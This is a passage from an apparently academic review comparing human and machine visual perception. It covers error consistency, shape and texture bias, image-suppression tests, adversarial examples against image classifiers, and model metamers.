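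The 2021 study also suggests that networks agree so well with one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and 0.10 between the two ResNet-50s. On silhouettes, the difference nearly disappeared (0.71 and 0.67). Training data seems to have more effect than design on which images a network fails on, though not equally for every kind of image.

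### New distortions for models trained on the web

Models trained on web images have seen plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small stickers cut from unrelated pictures. Each distortion comes in five strengths. Nineteen people each classified 600 images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one.

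The best model was right 67.5% of the time, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. The best person narrowly beat every model on mosaics and on images with a digital "glitch" effect. The models' biggest leads came when shapes or stickers covered the object, or when a checkerboard pattern changed its brightness. At full strength the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models that still answer correctly use whatever background is still visible.

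κ between models and people reached at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Their data cannot fully support that, because only one person judged each image, so there is no human–human κ to use as a ceiling. If two people would also have agreed at 0.45, the best models would be as consistent with people as people are with each other. The researchers also seem to have calculated κ over all the strengths together, which would tend to raise it. The use of background is better evidence of a difference, although it rests on the researchers' interpretation of which images the models got right.

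### How uncertain the numbers are

These comparisons mean little if κ would have differed on another sample of images. Many studies reported κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by *bootstrapping*. For a test of 400 images, for example, a computer draws 400 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates κ on this list and repeats the process thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

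The intervals for κ are wide. In simulations with 400 images, they spanned about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark. By the usual formula for large samples, the κ of 0.17 in the worked example would have an interval of about 0.01 to 0.33 if it came from 160 images, and about 0.10 to 0.23 if it came from 1,000.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. With few trials and very high accuracy, κ also comes out too low on average, because in some samples one of the two being compared will make no mistakes. Human accuracy of 50% would be best for reading κ as a share of copied answers, because the formula then works whatever the model's accuracy, but people lose motivation when they fail that often.

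Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the 2021 benchmark. The gap between people and models remained, but the ranking of the models was less certain. Each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it, though a typical resample kept about 94% of all pairs of models in their original order. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, CLIP remained first, but any of the next several models could have been second. The Brain-Score intervals are estimates, because the benchmark had not stored the models' individual answers and the team had to simulate them.

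### Newer models on silhouettes

Nearly all the models in these studies were image classifiers. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its four tasks depend on how people group what they see into wholes, which psychologists call Gestalt perception. Only the silhouette task had both correct answers and individual human responses, so it is the only one with a κ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had used the same silhouettes and the same ten people's answers in 2020.

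For each silhouette, the study compared whether a model recognised it with the share of the ten people who did. Calculated this way, κ measures *difficulty alignment*, the extent to which the same items are hard for people and the model. It is high when a model recognises the silhouettes that most people recognise and fails on those that most people miss.

People were right 71.9% of the time, and two people had an average κ of 0.489 with each other. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four reached the human–human κ:

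| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| *Average person* | *71.9%* | *0.489* |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

The other 30 models that were more accurate than people had a median κ equal to 78% of the κ between people. Accuracy and κ were only weakly related across the 45 models (rank correlation 0.38). SigLIP, which was trained on images and text much as CLIP was, is more accurate than CLIP but less consistent with people. Newer versions were not always more consistent with people, as with the two Claude Opus models.

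This result rests on only 80 silhouettes, less than a tenth of the number Klein and colleagues recommend. The researchers used the other half of the original 160 to fit a simple classifier for the models that do not answer in words. With so few images, the count of four models above the threshold could easily change. GPT-5.4-Pro cleared it by 0.004, after the researchers excluded six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer, and four more models scored between 0.47 and 0.48. Even the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human–human figure, so the data do not show that Claude agrees with people more than people agree with each other. One of the ten observers also agreed with the other nine slightly better than Claude did, at 0.616.

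The human data are also limited because people saw each silhouette for 200 milliseconds, while the models had no comparable restriction. The images and answers had also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. Still, most models beat people but fall short of human–human consistency, and that pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, even if the exact count is.

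On the other three tasks, the models that did best on silhouettes often did not stand out. One task was to pick the odd one out of three photographed objects. Claude Opus 4.6 made the usual human choice 40% of the time, and a model that always picked the same position would have scored 39%. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 56%, while the usual human choice stayed the same on a retest about 86% of the time. The models ranked differently on a similar task with three coloured chart marks, where GPT-5.4-Pro led with 77%.

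In the last task, models counted the differently coloured groups of dots in a scatterplot. People can keep only about 6 to 12 colours apart, but the models' accuracy showed no corresponding change in that range. Correlations between the rankings on the four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so a high κ on silhouettes is poor evidence that a model groups other things as people do.

### Putting distortions on a human scale

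Comparing κ across kinds of image raises another difficulty. A certain amount of blur and a certain loss of contrast have no common unit, so a model may look less human on blurred images only because they were harder. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* reuses the 2021 data and ranks distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. It first converts each accuracy *a* into a logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then:

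(mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowered everyone's accuracy to 50%, where the logit is 0, its score would be (0 − 2.14)/0.28, or −7.6. Blur and contrast settings that both score −7.6 are equally hard for people.

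The scores fell into four groups, which the study calls reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people were guessing and hardly agreed with each other. The study leaves that group out of its model rankings because a low κ there gives no information about the model. Earlier averages that included such images may have made models look less human than they are.

The study compared 31 models with people on the near and far groups of images, dividing each model's agreement by the human–human agreement on the same images. Models trained on both images and text did best overall. On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks were closer to people than were vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. On severely distorted images the order reversed, which a ranking that averaged the two groups would have hidden. The convolutional networks' κ fell almost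 to zero on heavily blurred or noisy images.

None of the 31 models came near the human–human ceiling. This does not conflict with the finding that four models reached it on silhouettes, because the 31 were mostly older designs and included none of the recent commercial assistants. The scale is also limited because it matches distortions only by their difficulty for people. A distortion that leaves people at 60% accuracy may leave a network at 20%, and unequal accuracy will then limit κ as before.

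κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it an oven, κ counts that as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore adds a second measure, which takes only the images that both got wrong and asks how often they chose the same wrong label, again corrected for chance. The two measures can differ sharply. On low-contrast images, people tended to fail on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. CAPA, an extension of κ for language models, likewise separates different wrong answers.

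### What a low or high κ says about strategy

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that two systems with the same strategy should fail on the same items, but that failing on the same items doesn't prove they share a strategy. A κ of zero would therefore show that the systems work differently.

Some direct evidence supports this. The 2020 study includes four networks that differ in how often they classify the shape–texture images by shape, as people usually do. As the share classified by shape rose from about 21% to 81%, the networks' κ with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. The networks' strategies were known from other evidence, and κ rose as those strategies became more like people's, though accuracy also rose because classifying by shape counted as correct.

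But the argument assumes that errors come from the strategy, and they can have other sources. Two students who both translate a text by looking up each word may make different mistakes because they own different dictionaries. Random lapses also lower κ. Among the ten people who named the silhouettes, κ between two individuals ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and nobody would conclude that the pair at 0.15 have different kinds of visual system. A low κ is good evidence of different strategies only if the accuracies are similar, the number of items is large, and people agree with one another much more than they agree with the model. The 2021 benchmark meets the last two conditions when all its data are taken together, but only partly meets the first.

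A high κ is even weaker evidence, because some items are hard for anyone. For example, people and models will both fail to identify a dog that is mostly hidden behind a sofa in a photograph, whatever features they rely on.

The convolutional networks in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* agreed with people fairly well under mild distortion, perhaps because shape and texture usually indicate the same answer when both are visible. The agreement almost disappeared under heavy blur or noise. Measuring κ only on the milder images would have missed this drop.

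## Measuring which visual features a decision depends on

Comparing errors can show that a person and a model fail on different pictures, but not which features either of them used. To find out, researchers alter one property of an image and see whether the answer changes. They have mostly studied shape and texture (a repeated surface pattern such as fur). The best-known test uses *cue-conflict* images, in which two features point to different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

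### Making and scoring the images

Researchers make these pictures by *style transfer*. They run two source images, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, through a vision network. They record which patterns the network detects at each position in the cat photograph, but only how strongly different patterns occur together in the skin image, regardless of position. A computer then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both records. The result has roughly the cat's contours and the elephant's skin texture.

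The usual score is the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model sees 1,280 images in which shape and texture suggest different categories. It names the shape's category 300 times, the texture's category 500 times and something else 480 times. Its shape bias is 300/800, or 37.5%, because the score ignores the 480 other answers. A much worse model with 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 1,200 others would also score 37.5%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model could get a high shape bias by naming a few shapes correctly and answering nonsense elsewhere.

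*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports *cue accuracy*, the share of trials on which the model names either category. It is 62.5% for the first model above and 6.25% for the second.

### The original experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the 1,280 images that most later studies reuse. Each image combines one of 160 photographs of objects with one of 48 textures from the same 16 categories. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, the texture was a picture of many of the same object side by side. The scoring leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category.

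Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reused these human answers in 2020 to calculate error consistency. Ten people categorized each image by clicking on an icon, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the figure was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Ten other people who were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

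The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Since the network's design was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training data. A network that could use only patches nine pixels wide put the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. This suggests that training on ordinary photographs puts little pressure on a network to learn whole outlines.

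A higher shape bias does not guarantee more human-like mistakes. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that a ResNet's shape bias rose after further training on altered images, but its error consistency with people fell.

### How later models scored

Some later models came close to the human score or reached it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer. Researchers can also use an image generator as a classifier by checking which label best accounts for a picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that generators used this way had a shape bias of 92% for Parti, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 99% for Imagen. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

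Vision-language models fell in between. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 to choose a category from a list, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Most scored higher than CLIP, which scored about 60%, although many of them use CLIP to process the image. OpenAI's GPT-4V refused to answer for about 10% of the images, which lowered its cue accuracy but didn't affect its shape bias.

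Averages also hide differences between objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture answers varied widely between categories.

### Problems with the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that cue-conflict images do not isolate the features they are meant to compare. The texture also carries colour and pieces of shape, since a texture made of many bottles contains bottle outlines. It usually covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence from the whole image. The human answers may be biased towards shape, because the icons people clicked on were simple outlines.

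*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds with an experiment that removed the background's texture and left the object unchanged. The networks' shape bias rose by about as much as it does with training on stylised images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in samples of the images. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, so part of the human preference for shape may come from textures that were hard to identify, but probably not all of it. Someone who recognised the two cues independently at those rates, and chose at random between them when they recognised both, would have a shape bias of about 71%, well below the human figure of 96%.

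The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, most of which have nothing to do with the test's 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed every label, convolutional networks named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, on average. When they allowed only labels from the test's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with every label allowed and 40% with only the test's categories.

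A network's shape bias score can rise even as the network becomes less accurate. When Kim and colleagues stored the parameters of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks' accuracy fell, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that presents each cue separately. It shows white contours on black for ten categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and shuffled patches of surface for ten categories with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A model gets a separate *sensitivity* for each cue:

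sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the right label among all the model's labels)

If a model ranked the right label first, second and fourth on three images, its sensitivity would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. The shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities, and the texture preference is 1 minus that. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Both sensitivities fell for the ResNets stored with fewer bits, as one would expect of damaged networks.

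REFINED-BIAS never shows the two cues together, so it measures how well a model recognises each one alone. This may not predict what the model does when the cues conflict. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues added less distinctive ones, the test no longer reliably detected the effects of training methods meant to encourage models to use shape.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

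Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one feature and measure how much accuracy remains. They took 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts its global shape, while using a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as wheels and ears. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges weakens texture, and converting the picture to grey removes colour.

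Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They chose from written labels instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
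| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Breaking up local shapes in the images reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than smoothing textures did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and that older ones depend mainly on local shape. Better training removed much of that dependence without changing the network's design. Overall, CLIP came closest to people.

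The conclusion rests on comparing features within one network. Texture still matters when the network is compared with people, because smoothing it lowered people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. Some of the other gaps between models and people depend on how the researchers scored the models. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the model's top answer at any probability, ConvNeXtV2's figure for local shape rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's.

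The results also depend on the kind of images the model is trained on. Compared with ResNet-50s trained on everyday photographs, those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. A test on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to which features matter to a model that classifies tissue slides.

Silhouettes are a more drastic form of suppression because they remove texture, colour and inner contours together. In *BareBones* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2-VL 7B fell from 79% on one set of pictures to 55% on their silhouettes, and LLaVA 1.5 13B fell from 70% to 39%. Such a drop shows a divergence from human cognition only if people do better on the same silhouettes. That is doubtful for some of the material, such as the 200 bird species. All 26 models always failed to recognise the same 137 species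 by silhouette, and most people would probably struggle with them too.

### Matching the amount of damage

Shuffling may cost a network more accuracy than smoothing simply because it destroys more of the picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe every image by a fixed set of measurements of its coarse and fine detail, which do not come from any of the networks they test. They then find the combinations of measurements that best separate the categories in unaltered images. Separability, *J*, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is:

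damage = 1 − (*J* for altered images / *J* for unaltered images)

If *J* falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape, each at many strengths. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

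Matching the damage may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. At one typical setting, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. Blur also softens contours, and Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved less edge structure than the smoothing filter they chose for their experiment. Jiang and colleagues did not test how well people recognise the altered pictures, so their result does not show whether networks differ from people. To test that, it may be better to match alterations by how much they lower human accuracy, as *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* did with distortions.

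### Three questions that need different tests

Part of the disagreement about texture comes from treating three questions as one:

- Which cue determines the answer when cues disagree?
- Which cue does ordinary recognition need?
- Which information does the model encode?

Cue-conflict images show only which cue a network follows when cues disagree. A network could follow texture in every conflict yet lose little accuracy when texture is removed, because shape and texture normally indicate the same object. To find out whether ordinary recognition needs a feature, one has to suppress that feature in ordinary pictures.

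A model may also encode a cue that has no visible effect on its answer. Gavrikov and colleagues found evidence of this by changing only the wording of the question. With different prompts, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%, while its cue accuracy hardly changed. In most models of this type, the prompt affects the language model but not the component that processes the image. That component must therefore have passed on information about both shape and texture.

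The answer probabilities would not have shown this. In another model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers on only 17.7% of the images. Usually it gave nearly all the probability to one cue, and its second choice was an unrelated category.

### What to report

Researchers who run a cue-conflict test should publish the number of shape, texture and other answers, and of refusals, both overall and for each category. They can then report the shape bias alongside the cue accuracy. They should also list the labels the model could choose from and, for a vision-language model, give the exact prompt and the results with at least one other wording. Human participants should see the same images and choose from written labels. In a separate task, they should name both cues, so that readers can tell a preference for shape from an inability to recognise the texture.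 Results with the background texture removed would show how much the score depends on it.

A report on a suppression test should give the type and strength of each alteration, an estimate of the damage it does, and people's accuracy on the same altered pictures. Each feature is worth testing with at least two alterations, since blur and edge-preserving smoothing, for example, both count as removing texture but may give different results. If the model will be used on X-rays or satellite images, the test should alter images of that kind.

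## Using specially built inputs to find where human and model perception separate

Altering ordinary pictures by hand only tests differences that a researcher has already thought of. A computer can instead search for inputs on which people and a model disagree, using the model's responses as a guide. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a model's answer changes while a person's normally does not. The computer can also search for images that look completely different to people but that the model treats as the same.

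### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a program multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a picture (from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive. The picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total is 0.4.

An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.6, and the program no longer reports a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by about 0.01. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, with *n* pixels, an average weight of size *m* and a change of ε to each pixel, this attack moves the total by ε*mn*. The effect therefore grows with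 the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

The same example can be described geometrically. Each picture is a point in a space with 10,000 directions, one for each pixel, and the pictures with a total of exactly zero form a flat boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the standard result that a picture's distance from this boundary is the absolute value of its total divided by the length of the weight vector. Here the distance is 0.4/1, or 0.4, while two pictures made of random pixels are about 41 apart. The shortest route across the boundary changes each pixel by 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

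Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a real classifier of this kind, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction that raised the classifier's error, the error rate rose to 99%, though people could still read the digits easily. A deep network has no single list of weights, but one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then shift each pixel in the direction that raises it. This works so well that Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to deep networks behaving too much like the simple classifier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave evidence against that explanation by showing that the networks' responses were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The simple classifier shows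 how tiny changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain how deep networks behave.

It also doesn't explain why people are not fooled. If people recognised cats with the same 10,000 weights, the altered picture would stop looking like a cat to them too.

### Predictive features that people overlook

One explanation for adversarial examples is that models use real evidence that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change an attacker is allowed to make to the input. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without changing anything a person relies on.

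To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog and altered it very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then put it in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose the wrong labels at random. In the other they used a fixed swap, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and from a simplified version of ImageNet:

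| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed swap of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed swap is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible dogs would label ordinary dogs as cats. The new network must have learned something about real cats from changes that people could hardly see. This also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar fragile features.

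Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention another researcher's examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately.

### Whether people respond to the same changes

If the fragile features are real regularities in photographs, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the pictures to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network an added stage that blurred images roughly as the eye does. The alterations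 were as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps, so people could see them, but people with unlimited time would generally still have named the right object.

As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but meant the noise no longer lined up with the picture. In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to analyse the same data, and reports an average rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls.

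Some of that rise could come from noise covering important parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the options were cat and dog. In all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time. Degrading the picture alone would not have pushed them towards one particular wrong answer.

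Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, removed the time limit. In eight experiments, about 1,800 people saw images that had fooled networks, including abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. In most of the experiments, people had to guess the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this exaggerates the agreement. When people chose from 48 labels, someone who matched the machine on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. They calculated the average agreement instead:

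| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 options | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner, 2 options | 73.5% | 50% |
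| Objects with altered surfaces, 2 options | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the abstract patterns and offered wrong labels that shared some obvious feature with the image. For an orange curve that the network had labelled a "volcano", the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. Another group, given the same images with randomly chosen wrong labels, agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 of its categories. People were probably making sensible guesses from colour and outline, which narrow down the options but do not pick out a volcano.

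Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could decipher the smallest alterations. For example, they did not expect anyone to see a gibbon in a slightly altered image of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon. Some of these changes are too small for a monitor to display, so a person's failure to see them may reflect the limits of eyes and screens more than how people recognise objects.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps, with no time limit. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as a picture of an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. In some blocks of trials, people had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Because the right choice depended on the question, a preference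 for the sharper picture could not produce the effect.

With the smallest alteration, people's choices matched its predicted effect 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the images. Averaged over the four sizes of alteration, people were about 5 to 7 points above chance. Some people may not have been paying attention, but that could explain only a small part of the gap between them and the network. People seem to pick up the same evidence as networks but give it far less weight, which makes the features less alien than they first looked. This shared sensitivity is little help to someone checking a single image, because a 52% tendency only shows up over thousands of judgements.

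The overlap may be larger for networks that resist attacks better. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images that had fooled such a network, with a short list of possible answers. The audience mostly made the same mistakes as the network, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. An informal poll on two images is weak evidence, but if an alteration changes what people see, it is no longer clear that the network has made an error.

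### Images that are the same only to the model

Adversarial examples expose changes that affect a model but that people ignore. Researchers can use *model metamers* to find differences that people notice but a model ignores. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural input, though it may look different to people.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing while it viewed a photograph. To make a metamer of the photograph, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced almost the same activity at that stage. Each later stage works only from the output of the one before, so the network also gave the metamer the same label as the photograph.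 If people ignore the same differences that the network ignores, they should recognise the object in the metamer too.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers made from early stages, but their accuracy was close to guessing on those made from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many of these last-stage images looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Training on stylised pictures, which raises a network's shape bias, made no difference.

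Adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly, made the network's metamers significantly more recognisable to people, though still not fully. Training with random noise of the same size did not help. Yet among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant to attack, and people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. A network can therefore become more human-like on one of these tests without improving on the other.

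How well people recognised a network's metamers also closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. An image that only one network can recognise reflects a peculiarity of that network, so such images are not evidence that machines share a single non-human way of seeing. The metamers were also generated from noise, unlike any image a camera would produce. They show that a network ignores differences that matter to people, but not that it will often encounter such images in use.

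Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, keeps only the model's answer fixed and tries to measure how quickly people lose theirs. A program repeatedly adjusts a photograph to keep the model confident in the correct label, while forcing the image to stay at least a chosen distance from the original. In a pilot study, five people named CIFAR-10 pictures altered in this way, or pictures with the same amount of random noise:

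| Distance from the original | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, specially altered | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| Model, specially altered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A distance of 16 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.29 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that distance, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

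The 92-point gap is less informative than it looks. The model scores 100% because Borji kept only images that it still labelled correctly. Random noise confused people about as much, so the special alterations did not target human vision in particular. The result is based on 260 judgements in all, with only 12 for the special alterations at the largest distance. The study does show that one model can still label an image correctly after people can no longer read it. Other models often fail on these images too. CLIP, for example, labelled only 24% of the most heavily altered ones correctly.

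### How much of image space a category fills

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) connect small adversarial attacks with noise-like images that a network confidently assigns to a category. They study a category's *perceptual manifold*, the set of all possible images that a network assigns to the category with a probability above 90%. The human counterpart for cats would be all the images that a person would confidently call a cat.

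A CIFAR-10 picture is 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The dimension of a set of pictures is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. Photographs of cats vary in pose, lighting and fur, but most combinations of pixel changes would not turn one such photograph into another plausible photograph.

Nobody can list every image in a network's manifold, so Salvatore and colleagues draw a sample. They start with random pixels, adjust them step by step to raise the network's probability for "cat", and stop once it passes 90%. They repeat this about a million times, then estimate the manifold's dimension in two ways.

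The *participation ratio* counts the directions in which the sample varies, giving more weight to those with more variation. If the variances along the separate directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

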